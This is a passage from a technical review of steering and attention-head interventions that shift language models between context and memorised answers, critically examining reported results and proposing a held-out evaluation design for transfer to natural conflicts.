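Lou and colleagues report four different shares of memorised answers for Llama on MacNoise after steering towards memory: 57.5% in the table of results on the fitting datasets, 60.0% in the transfer table, 73.5% in the comparison with control directions, and 72.4% in the analysis of steering strength. The share without steering is about 46% in all four places, so a different set of questions is unlikely to account for the whole spread. They do not explain the differences.

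A steering direction fitted on MacNoise should do at least as well on that dataset as one fitted on NQ-Swap, yet the NQ-Swap direction scored higher, which would mean that more than 100% of the gain survived transfer. With Mistral steered towards context, the NQ-Swap direction gained 21.2 points, while the MacNoise direction gained 7.3 in the table for the fitting datasets. A transferred direction is unlikely to be three times as good as one fitted on the test dataset, so the two tables probably differ in some setting and are not a reliable basis for calculating how much of the gain survives transfer.

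The steering strength is one possible explanation. Lou and colleagues write that they fixed it on NQ-Swap, but the selected values in their strength analysis differ across datasets. The comparison with control directions may also use different strengths from the transfer table. On CounterFact, the control fitted on irrelevant passages reached 49.1%, compared with 38.9% for the conflict direction in the transfer table.

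Missing answers may also affect the rates. The strength analysis lists the number of "valid" generations beside each rate but doesn't define "valid", and this number falls under steering. The last column below shows the rates recalculated with every answer lost under steering counted as a miss.

| Dataset | Memorised answer before steering | After steering, as published | Valid answers, before → after | After steering, counting lost answers as misses |
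|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 16% | 86% | 1,711 → 1,687 | 84% |
| MacNoise | 47% | 72% | 1,047 → 749 | 52% |
| MemoTrap | 67% | 86% | 624 → 465 | 64% |
| CounterFact | 36% | 48% | 2,160 → 1,565 | 35% |

Counted this way, steering towards memory still helps a lot on ParaConflict and slightly on MacNoise, but makes the model give the memorised answer slightly less often on MemoTrap and CounterFact. This count may be too harsh, since an invalid generation might still contain a usable answer. Neither way of counting reproduces the figures in the transfer table, which fall between the two versions on three of the four datasets. A small increase in steering strength can also sharply reduce the number of valid answers, which fell on MacNoise from 689 at a strength of 1.8 to 159 at 2.0.

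Lou and colleagues write that they keep a question only if the model gives the false answer after reading the passage. This rule seems to apply only to the questions used to compute the direction. The test questions can't have passed it, because the unmodified Llama gave the memorised answer to 33.7% of those in NQ-Swap. An appendix describes a looser rule for evaluation, which requires only that the model answer correctly without the passage. The looser rule makes the test better because it includes cases where the model gave its memorised answer despite the passage.

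The scoring searches the first 256 tokens of each reply for the two candidate answers and counts the reply as following a source only if the other source's answer is absent. To check this method, Lou and colleagues had a language model label 100 replies per dataset. The totals were similar (on ParaConflict, string matching found both answers in 34% of the replies and the language model in 30%), but this doesn't show that the two methods agreed on individual replies. By string matching, the tested model hedged or mentioned both answers in 23% of the sampled replies on CounterFact and 32% on MemoTrap. Steering can therefore raise the measured rate of following memory by removing the other answer from a reply that already contained the memorised one.

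### Deliberately false evidence and retrieved evidence

All of these conflicts are synthetic. Two of the more complex tasks come closer to testing whether the direction also works on real text, because both supply documents with each question. RGB has 100 questions, each with up to three deliberately falsified passages, and counts the false answer as correct. When asked who won the 2018 football World Cup final, the unmodified model correctly answered France, while the steered model answered Germany, which raises the score. CRAG supplies snippets from web searches, which may be outdated, off-topic or only partly relevant, and its own evaluator scores the answers.

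| Model | RGB | Gain | CRAG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 → 82.0 | 20.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 → 79.0 | 7.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.0 → 88.0 | 17.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.0 → 86.0 | 5.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 | 1.2 |

The data are compatible with a direction fitted on false passages working well on other false passages and hardly at all on retrieved text. That is the obvious interpretation, but the data don't establish it, because a wrong answer means different things on the two benchmarks.

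On RGB, the passages are supposed to contain the answer scored as correct, so nearly every miss is a failure to follow them. A model can miss a CRAG question for many reasons, so the low starting scores there may leave less room for improvement than they seem to. The search may have returned nothing useful, or the question may require the model to compare dates or do arithmetic. Trusting the snippets more does not help in either case, and it does harm if they are out of date.

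On RGB, steering corrected 53% of Llama's misses (20 of 38). If it corrected the same share of the CRAG cases where the snippets contain the right answer but Llama ignores them, such cases would need to make up only 4% of the questions to produce a gain of 2.1 points. The same rough calculation gives 10% for Qwen, 2% for Gemma and 5% for Mistral. These figures are believable because Kortukov and colleagues found that models kept their memorised answer against a real correction at most 6.2% of the time. The direction could therefore work equally well on both benchmarks and still produce the contrast in the table.

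The same contrast appears in Lou and colleagues' tests of ContextFocus, a 2026 steering method meant to keep answers faithful to the context. With Llama, it gained 7.0 points on RGB and 0.8 on CRAG. With Gemma, it gained 6.0 on RGB and 0.3 on CRAG. The contrast is therefore not limited to a direction fitted on NQ-Swap, which suggests that the benchmarks account for at least part of it.

Some of the gains are also too small to be certain. Lou and colleagues sampled 500 of CRAG's 2,698 development questions. If each answer scores 0 or 1, gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points amount to a net change of about 5 to 13 answers. On RGB, Mistral's gain is five answers. Even if steering spoiled none of its other answers, a sign test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.06. (An appendix lists Llama's gain on CRAG as 2.6 points, but the two scores beside it differ by 2.1.)

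Lou and colleagues define positive strengths as steering towards memory, but in their RGB examples the model switches at positive strengths from the true answer to the false one in the passages. They probably reversed the sign for these tasks without saying so. If they didn't, the direction had opposite effects on RGB and NQ-Swap. The examples also come from runs at several strengths on the task questions themselves. Lou and colleagues state that they used NQ-Swap to fix the strengths behind the scores, and readers could confirm this from a list of those strengths with their signs.

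It is also unclear what the direction represents. One of the largest gains outside RGB is on LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a model connects a new message with something the user mentioned earlier. Qwen's score rose from 28.2 to 45.4, more than twice its gain on RGB. Lou and colleagues interpret such gains as a general preference for information in the prompt, yet they conclude from their controls that transfer reflects competition between sources. The LoCoMo-Plus result fits the first explanation better, because nothing in the model's training contradicts what a user said about their own life.

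Lou and colleagues propose a better experiment themselves. They would sample 50 to 100 of the unmodified model's errors on CRAG before looking at any steered output, have people mark whether the snippets contain the answer, fix the steering strength in advance, and report the gain for each cause of error. This would show whether steering corrects the errors that come from ignoring good evidence, which the overall score can't show.

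The study also doesn't settle whether this direction transfers better than earlier ones. It tests the most similar earlier direction, from Minder and colleagues, only on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. On NQ-Swap, that direction raised Llama's share of memorised answers to 53.5%, compared with 56.8% for Lou and colleagues' direction. When steering towards context on the same model and dataset, ContextFocus did slightly better than Lou and colleagues' direction (56.8% compared with 55.5%).

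### Directions fitted to other contrasts

The main worry about Lou and colleagues' direction is that it mostly represents whether a passage is present. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, avoid this by giving the model a sentence in both conditions. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, one sentence falsely states that it is in the Americas. The other mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. Both sentences contain the false answer and are about the same length, so the difference between the two conditions' average activations can't represent whether there is a string to copy. It could still represent whether the sentence mentions Elkhorn Ridge, which only the false claim does.

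They computed one vector for each model from 7,642 such pairs, covering 27 kinds of fact, and tested it on PopQA and EntityQuestions, two sets of questions about named entities. When a template sentence asserted a false answer, the unmodified models almost never gave the true one. Steering towards memory raised the rate of true answers on PopQA to 66% for Gemma2-2B, about 74% for T5Gemma-2B and 25% for OLMo-2-1B. On EntityQuestions, the rate was about 74% for T5Gemma-2B and 36% for OLMo-2-1B; for Gemma2-2B, the text gives 42% and a figure caption 53%. When the sentence only mentioned the false answer in passing, steering towards context made Gemma2-2B copy it on 34% of PopQA questions, T5Gemma-2B on 46% and OLMo-2-1B on 15%.

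Only the vector was carried over unchanged in these tests. The rates are the highest found by searching over layers on the test questions, and for two of the models the best layer for steering towards memory differed between the two datasets. A layer chosen in advance would presumably have given lower rates.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Copying required a strength of 3, worked at several positions in the prompt and left the text fluent. Recall required a strength of 30, made the text noticeably less fluent and worked only when they added the vector at the false answer. However, recall had the higher success rate, at 66% against 34% for copying with Gemma2-2B on PopQA. The two tests start from different sentences, one assertive and one irrelevant, so neither comparison is exact. At a strength of 100, the scores were often high although the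 text was incoherent, so a tester who checks only the score may choose a strength that makes the model unusable.

This study's results differ most from Lou and colleagues' on where an edit works. Farahani and colleagues found that editing at the last token of the prompt was too late to restore the memorised answer, while Lou and colleagues steer all four of their models towards memory from that position. Lou and colleagues' models are several times larger, their vectors represent different contrasts, and Farahani and colleagues' prompt tells the model to copy the answer if the context contains it. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. In practice, adding a vector at the false answer requires knowing where that answer is. This is easy in a template, but in a retrieved article somebody would first have to identify the claim in doubt. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that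 they did not test real retrieved contexts.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested a steering direction across a much larger change of task, from factual questions about capital cities and Olympic winners to programming. For the programming conflicts, they had a model write Python, told it that a function it had used no longer exists, and asked again. Code that still uses the function counts as following memory, and code without it usually counts as following the context. They measured how often steering switched answers to the intended source, counting only answers that did not already follow it.

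| Direction fitted on | Tested on | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Code | 2.8% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Code (HumanEvalPlus) | The same | 18.5% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Code (MBPPPlus) | The same | 20.2% | 11.9% | 8.4% |

In the two smaller models, the borrowed direction did far worse than the native ones. In the 8B model, it did about as well, but none of the three directions had much effect. Each experiment used 100 conflict prompts, so 12.6% represents about a dozen switched answers. Some of those may be unrelated to trust, since any disturbance that makes the model write different code can remove the function. A comparison with random vectors would help. The abstract presents 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results give the same number as the plain success rate.

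Bae and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether an answer will come from memory or from the context. At most layers, probes trained on factual questions were right only about half the time on code, no better than guessing, but at the best layer of the 8B model they reached 80.65%. A probe can therefore detect a signal in a new task even when adding the corresponding vector changes few answers, so probe accuracy does not show that steering transfers.

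The most worrying result comes from a much smaller change. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied assistants that save notes about earlier conversations and put the relevant ones back into the prompt. These notes count as context in the sense used here, although the field calls them memory. In Qwen3-8B, they computed a direction from the difference between prompts with and without a saved note, within ten features near the end of the model. They computed another from the same facts presented as an ordinary passage, without the heading or instructions that mark a saved note. Then they added each direction to both kinds of prompt, using notes and passages that contradicted the model. Their measure is

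$$M = \log P(\text{context's answer}) - \log P(\text{memorised answer}),$$

and the table shows how much $M$ changed.

| Direction fitted on | Tested on saved notes | Tested on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Saved notes | −2.30 | +1.02 |
| Ordinary passages | −0.02 | +0.32 |

In natural logarithms, a change of −2.30 is a tenfold fall in the odds of the context's answer over the memorised one. The same vector at the same strength nearly tripled those odds when the fact appeared in an ordinary passage. The facts and questions were the same, so the framing reversed the effect. The two directions are fairly similar (cosine similarity 0.74), so geometric similarity is a poor guide to whether one direction can replace another.

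The exact numbers may not be reliable. Mao and colleagues describe −2.30 as the correct result and +1.02 as the wrong sign, but elsewhere they define the direction so that adding it should make the model rely more on the note. In a closely related experiment with the same model, strength and note format, $M$ rose by 0.10 instead of falling by 2.30. Despite these inconsistencies, one vector had opposite effects under two framings. Before measuring how far a direction derived elsewhere moves the answers in a new prompt format, a tester should use a few questions with known answers to check which way it moves them.

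## Testing other prompt wordings, subject areas and model families

Mao and colleagues reversed the effect of a steering vector by changing how the prompt presented a fact. Two teams at the University of Amsterdam have looked for similar fragility in an intervention on attention heads by re-running it with other wordings, subject areas and models. (The teams have a member in common, so their replications are not fully independent.)

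In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) designed the intervention for prompts that state a falsehood and then begin the same sentence again, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Answering Apple, which is true, counts as following memory, and answering Google counts as following the context. They mainly studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, which ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

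Converting each attention head's output into scores for the two answers showed that two heads near the end of the model provided about 70% of the support for the true answer. Both did so indirectly, by attending to the false answer and lowering its score.

A head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. The intervention multiplies one weight in each of these two heads:

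$$A_{ij}' = \alpha A_{ij},$$

where $i$ is the last token of the prompt and $j$ is the false answer. Ortu and colleagues tried values of 2, 5, 10 and 100 for $\alpha$ and chose 5, which gave the most true answers. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, where they changed three heads, it rose from 30% to 50%.

### New wordings with the same heads

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) first checked the data from Ortu and colleagues, who had meant to include only facts that the model could recall. Without the false sentence, GPT-2 small's top answer was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues rebuilt the set with 6,098 prompts that GPT-2 small could complete correctly. The original result held up, with true answers rising from 4.98% to 46.15%.

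They then kept the heads and the multiplier fixed and changed the prompt wording. They call the intervention an ablation, although multiplying a weight by five strengthens it. The table gives the share of true answers among responses that gave either the true or the false answer.

| Prompt | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Redefine" | 4.98% | 46.15% |
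| Opens with "Review" | 1.90% | 30.83% |
| Opens with "Fact Check" | 3.39% | 32.12% |
| Opens with "Verify" | 4.26% | 42.74% |
| Opens with "Assess" | 6.38% | 49.13% |
| Opens with "Validate" | 6.28% | 50.16% |
| Opens with "Redefine", ends with a direct question | 49.8% | 94.02% |

The intervention worked with every opening word, adding between 29 and 44 points. Changing the end of the prompt had a larger effect on the unmodified model. When the prompt ended with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time without the intervention. Asking a question was therefore about as effective as changing the heads, probably because the model no longer had a half-finished copy of the false sentence to complete. The comparison is inexact because the question set has only 4,329 prompts, including some new ones, and went through another round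 of filtering.

The 94.02% in the last row overstates accuracy because it leaves out answers that were neither true nor false. With the intervention, GPT-2 small gave 2,751 true answers, 175 false ones and about 1,400 that were neither, so it was right on 64% of all question prompts. The intervention removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, changed the sentence structure instead. The plain form is "iPhone was developed by Google", the "Consider" version is "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", and another version opens with "Many people know". They used each structure for both the false sentence and the sentence the model had to complete, and tried several values of $\alpha$ on all 10,000 GPT-2 prompts.

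The best $\alpha$ they tried on the original plain sentences was 10. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how much of the best available gain a developer would keep by fixing $\alpha$ at 10 and moving to another structure.

| False sentence → sentence to complete | True answers, unmodified | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 10$ | Retained gain at $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain → plain | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 100% |
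| Consider → Consider | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% | 100% |
| Plain → Consider | 6.0% | 61.8% | 39.2% | 60% |
| Consider → plain | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% | 59% |
| Many people know → plain | 19.3% | 69.9% | 38.2% | 37% |

On the original sentences, the two values of $\alpha$ give results less than three points apart, so a developer would have little reason to prefer either, but on the last row the results are 32 points apart. Fixing $\alpha$ at 5 would have kept at least 64% of the best gain on all nine combinations that Campregher and colleagues tested. When several settings do about equally well on the tuning data, trying them on a few reworded prompts before freezing one is an easy precaution.

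### Prompts whose subject names the answer

The intervention did much worse in some subject areas than in others. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts with an automatic classifier, more than half fell under cars or computers. Nearly all of these are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". With the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three areas: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. False answers were still more common in areas such as entertainment and law, where prompts tend to be about facts such as a celebrity's citizenship.

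Campregher and colleagues measured the effect of this clue more directly. The subject contains the true answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With $\alpha$ at 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 71% of the prompts with the clue and 23% of those without it. In another 45% of the prompts without the clue, it gave neither answer.

The clue matters so much because the two heads make the model less likely to repeat the false answer but do little to retrieve the true one. Once the false answer is less likely, GPT-2 small can repeat "Honda" from "Honda Aviator". If the subject doesn't contain the answer, the model has to recall the fact, and it often fails.

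Filtering for facts that the model has memorised may have made the problem worse. A small model can complete "Honda Aviator is produced by" correctly without having memorised anything about the Aviator, so prompts like this pass the filter. Campregher and colleagues suggest that this is why the clue appears in 62% of GPT-2's prompts but only 29% of those for Pythia-6.9B, which has memorised more facts. On Pythia's prompts without the clue, the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%, so it did recover some memorised facts. Anyone checking a model's memory by asking a question without a passage should therefore also check that the question doesn't contain the answer.

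Neither study proves that the clue is the only cause, because prompts about cars and celebrities also differ in wording, difficulty and the type of answer. Removing "Honda" from "Honda Aviator" and asking again would isolate the clue's effect. Dotsinski and colleagues tried a second dataset, MQuAKE, but only 228 of its 8,346 prompts passed their filters. The clearest improvement was on nine prompts about computers, where true answers rose from two to eight. They tested opening words and subject areas only on GPT-2 small.

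Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the heads respond to falsehood or just to repetition. They replaced the false answer in the prompt with the true one, so the model only had to repeat it. The intervention still did harm, which it would not have done if the heads suppressed only false statements. GPT-2 small's share of true answers fell below 90% at $\alpha = 5$ and below 70% at $\alpha = 10$. Pythia also fell below 70% at $\alpha = 10$, mostly answering with words such as "the" or "also".

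The intervention therefore makes the model less likely to repeat the word in a particular position, whether or not that word is right. With the Brussels Times report, it would discourage the correct answer, Spain. Someone would also have to locate the answer in the article first, because the intervention changes only the attention given to that word.

### Heads that change roles

Repeating a false claim in another form can change what an attention head does. Li and colleagues removed heads from Gemma-2B one at a time and measured the probabilities of both answers to questions about capital cities. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer after a one-sentence falsehood. The "context" and "memory" columns show the change in the probability of each source's answer.

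| Head removed | Context, one sentence | Memory, one sentence | Context, paragraph | Memory, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

If a developer chose the last two heads using one-sentence falsehoods and removed them to make the model rely more on context, the model would rely less on context when given paragraphs. A head's effect can also reverse between subject areas. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favours the context's answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when the answer is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

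Li and colleagues explain these reversals with a toy transformer that has two layers and one head in each. The first head labels every token with the token before it. The second head has two functions. It can use those labels to find what followed an earlier copy of the current word, and repeat it. It can also attend to the subject and recall a fact about it. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the attention scores for copying and recall, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ the strengths with which the head then promotes each answer. The model gives the memorised answer if

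$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4,$$

and otherwise copies from the context.

When a model copies an answer instead of recalling the fact, a search for the heads responsible may pick out both heads, since both contribute to copying. If a developer removes just the first head, the labels disappear and the second head can only recall the fact. Removing the second head as well deletes the memorised answer the developer wanted.

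JuICE avoids this by first running the model without intervening and recording the heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds a positive multiple of the recorded output to some heads and a negative multiple to others. In the toy model the multiple is negative, which cancels the second head's earlier copying and leaves the newly recalled fact in place.

Li and colleagues tested whether the extra run matters by scaling the same heads in a single run. After paragraph-length falsehoods, Gemma-2B gave the true answer 52.7% of the time with one run and 73.4% with two. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 73.7% and 84.7%.

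JuICE's filter removes attention heads that do harm when the prompt contains no false text, a one-sentence falsehood or a paragraph-length one. A newspaper report resembles none of these, so the heads that remain could still do harm when the model reads one.

The heads that JuICE selected using capital-city prompts also worked on ParaConflict's five other subjects. On company headquarters, for example, Llama-3-8B's rate of true answers after a false paragraph rose from 1.8% to 74.8%, close to its 80.3% with no false text. The heads that PH3 selected using capital cities were less reliable. On headquarters in Llama-2-7B, they gave 74.0% true answers after one-sentence falsehoods, about the same as JuICE's heads, but only 12.1% after false paragraphs.

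JuICE also worked after some rewording of the prompts. With the paraphrases, Llama-3-8B gave the true answer about 71% of the time after either type of falsehood, down from about 84% with the original wording. But the published paraphrases mostly add phrases such as "According to the textbook" and still end by repeating the opening of the false sentence. A question with no unfinished sentence after it, like those of Dotsinski and colleagues, would be a harder test.

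When JuICE steered models towards context instead, the heads chosen from proverbs raised the share of context answers by an average of 39 points on proverbs and 13 points on NQ-Swap across six models. Context-aware decoding, which doesn't use selected heads, did better on NQ-Swap in three of the six. In StableLM2-1.6B, it raised the score from 10.4% to 37.0%, while JuICE reached only 13.0%.

### Repeating the recipe in another model

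If changing the same heads works poorly on new prompts, those heads don't transfer, but the procedure for finding and changing heads might still work. Dotsinski and colleagues noticed that slightly different heads mattered most in entertainment and law, but they tested the original two. Heads selected on prompts from those areas might have worked better.

Only the method for finding heads can carry over to an unrelated model, because a specific head such as "layer 10, head 7" has no counterpart there. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B and found one head that strongly favoured the context's answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the head that favoured the context, or multiplying the relevant attention of the two heads that most strongly opposed it by five, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

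The recipe failed, at least with these settings, and there are two possible explanations. Llama may spread the work over so many heads that changing two has little effect, or the search may have missed the important heads. The search relies on converting the output of intermediate layers into word scores, which can be unreliable in larger models. In Llama, these scores stayed near zero through the first 15 layers and then jumped in the last one, which Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain.

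Li and colleagues' results make it less likely that Llama lacks suitable heads. They searched the closely related Llama-3-8B by changing each head and measuring the effect on the answer. After one-sentence falsehoods, JuICE, which uses up to ten heads of each kind, raised the share of true answers from 11.0% to 84.2%, and PH3 raised it to 78.1%. Dotsinski and colleagues used different prompts and a different number of heads, so their failure could still come from changing too few heads.

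The table compares PH3 and JuICE across model families by their average share of true answers over six subjects. Li and colleagues repeated each method's procedure in every model, including the choice of heads and strengths.

| Model | No false text | False paragraph, unmodified | False paragraph, PH3 | False paragraph, JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5% | 0.2% | 54.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.7% | 0.4% | 39.2% | 84.7% |
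| Gemma-2B | 78.1% | 0.2% | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 77.0% | 1.8% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 62.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 59.8% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 63.5% |

PH3 had no effect in Phi-2, although it worked in the other five models. JuICE's success in Phi-2 shows that changing a few heads can restore the true answer there, so PH3 failed because of how it chose or changed them. Li and colleagues' version of PH3 may also have removed far fewer heads than the original.

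How well steering recipes work also varies across model families. Lou and colleagues' refitted directions worked in all four families they tested, but Farahani and colleagues' recipe restored the true answer about three times as often in T5Gemma-2B as in OLMo-2-1B. A weak result may also mean that the model didn't know the facts, so a comparison between families needs a column like "No false text" in the table above.

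### How 31 unmodified models respond

Even a recipe that works in every model family has to start from the model's default behavior, which varies greatly. Fouilhé and colleagues measured this behavior in 31 models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3), with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

For each model, the researchers stated a false capital and then asked for the capital in five ways. Qwen3-14B had the largest swing, from preferring the memorised capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format to 95% with an "Of course" sentence. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2% with the same change. The abstract gives a lower maximum of 80 points, which may come from a separate experiment on Pythia alone, for which an appendix reports swings of at least 80 points.

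The GPT-2 models were the least sensitive to wording, with differences of 7 to 16 points between the most and least favourable versions. This low sensitivity is worrying for the replications, because most of their wording tests used GPT-2 small. It also seems to conflict with the 45-point effect that Dotsinski and colleagues found when they asked GPT-2 small a direct question, possibly because their prompts often contain the answer in a product name, while a question about the capital of Poland gives no such clue.

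Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, also has no consistent effect on the rate of memorised answers. The table shows how many percentage points it added.

| Facts | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
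| Average of all six subjects | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

The two post-trained versions of Ministral-3 moved in opposite directions from the same base model. Individual models differed even more. On book authors, post-training lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 59.8 points and raised Ministral-3-8B Instruct's by 61.6. A developer who tunes an intervention on a base model therefore can't assume the same strength will suit its instruction-tuned version. However, Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without the chat formatting that post-trained models expect, so these figures may not match how the models behave as assistants.

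Replacing the false sentence with a fluent paragraph that supports it made all 31 models follow the context more often, by a median of 19 points (range 1 to 57). The smallest increases were in GPT-2 models that already followed the context more than 90% of the time.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reconciles two older findings by pointing to the quality of the evidence. Models kept the memorised answer in 47% of cases after entity substitution, but followed fluent counter-evidence 96% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues' result fits that explanation, but their paragraphs also repeat the false answer several times. Stating the false sentence twice was enough to make Pythia models prefer its answer 85% to 97% of the time, so repetition may account for much of the effect attributed to fluency.

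Irrelevant text can affect models from different families in opposite ways. Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's preference for the false capital from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered that preference by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B, so a test on Pythia alone would have led to the wrong prediction for the other two.

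The smallest models seem to prefer the city mentioned in the claim almost regardless of whether the claim is affirmative or negative. After a claim that a city was the capital, Pythia-160M preferred that city 96% of the time; after a claim that it was *not* the capital, the figure was 97%. For Pythia-12B, the figures were 51% and 9%. An intervention that reduces copying could look very effective in the smaller model, where copying explains nearly everything, and do much less in a model whose preference depends on the claim's meaning.

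### Larger models and reasoning models

Ortu and colleagues, Dotsinski and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all intervened on attention heads in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lou and colleagues report that varying the steering strength also shifts answers smoothly in larger instruction-tuned models, but they tested transfer between datasets only on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. CUB includes some tests of fine-tuning and decoding on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

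For larger models, most evidence on interventions comes from changing the prompt. CUB tested prompting on GPT-4.1 and on Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 instructions about which source to use, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* studies GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these GPT models or give outsiders access to their activations, so only OpenAI could test steering or head removal on them. These results show that large models still have difficulty with conflicts, but leave open whether intervening on heads or activations would help.

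Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Fouilhé and colleagues included three, the Ministral-3 Reasoning models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but limited every model to ten tokens of output. They acknowledge that this leaves no room for extended reasoning, so their results describe the models' immediate answers. Lou and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, which can also reason at length, but scored only the first 256 tokens of each reply.

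A longer chain of reasoning could weaken or strengthen the effect of an intervention applied at the end of the prompt. The reasoning might identify a contradiction between a passage and what the model learned in training, and override the intervention, or it might build an argument on the answer that the intervention favoured. To find out, a tester would have to let the model finish reasoning, score only its final answer, and compare it with the same model's immediate answer to the same conflict.

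## Designing a held-out evaluation that would establish transfer

No experiment so far has settled whether an intervention tuned on synthetic conflicts works unchanged on natural ones. CUB retuned most methods for each dataset, and Lou and colleagues tested their direction mainly on synthetic conflicts. The replications with attention heads changed the wording but kept the template falsehoods. A better test can use existing techniques, but the tester has to make the decisions in the right order. Suppose a developer has fitted a steering direction on NQ-Swap in Llama-3.1-8B, with one strength for steering towards context and another for steering towards memory, and wants to show that it works on retrieved text.

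### State the claim and its range

A claim of transfer should be specific enough to fail a test, which "works on retrieved text" is not. A testable claim would be that the direction and both strengths, left unchanged, make Llama-3.1-8B follow whichever source a judge names, on both real updates and published falsehoods. The claim should also include numerical limits, for example that the frozen intervention keeps at least 70% of the gain from refitting, beats the best prompt, and lowers scores by at most 3 points where there is no conflict. Other limits may suit other uses, but the developer has to choose them before seeing any results.

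Evaluators also have to specify what kind of change the claim covers. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds in *WILDS*, a benchmark of changes that arise in real use. In domain generalisation, the test data come from groups that were absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the groups are the same but their proportions change. An intervention fitted on swapped passages and used on Reddit posts is a case of domain generalisation. Subpopulation shift occurs when an intervention is fitted on a mixture with few falsehoods and used where falsehoods are common. Testing for it requires a separate score for each group, so that readers can work out the result for their own mixture.

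Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones. They cite image models that handle artificially corrupted pictures but not pictures from another dataset, and a method that improved performance on a standard vision dataset but consistently hurt it on satellite images. Language models may behave differently, but a claim about natural conflicts still has to be tested on natural conflicts.

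### Freeze every setting

The developer next writes down every setting, including those that look like technical details. In experiments by Lou and colleagues, moving the vector from the question-final token position to the answer-final one raised Llama's share of memorised answers on NQ-Swap from 56.8% to 65.6%, but lowered Qwen's from 54.6% to 47.1%. A developer who chose the position after seeing the test results could gain almost nine points in Llama from that choice alone.

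Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much such choices matter for image classifiers. They trained classifiers on several groups of images, tested them on a group left out of training, and compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between image and label changes from group to group. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features that work equally well in every group.

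| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training groups | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training group in turn, left out of fitting | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Spare images from the test group | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The special method leads by almost 12 points when settings are chosen on the test group, but has no lead when they are chosen on spare images from the training groups. Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Averaged over seven datasets, access to the test group added only about two points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still treat results obtained with that access as invalid for benchmarking. Researchers who publish such results should say how they chose the settings and limit their access to the test group. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited themselves to 20 settings per method.

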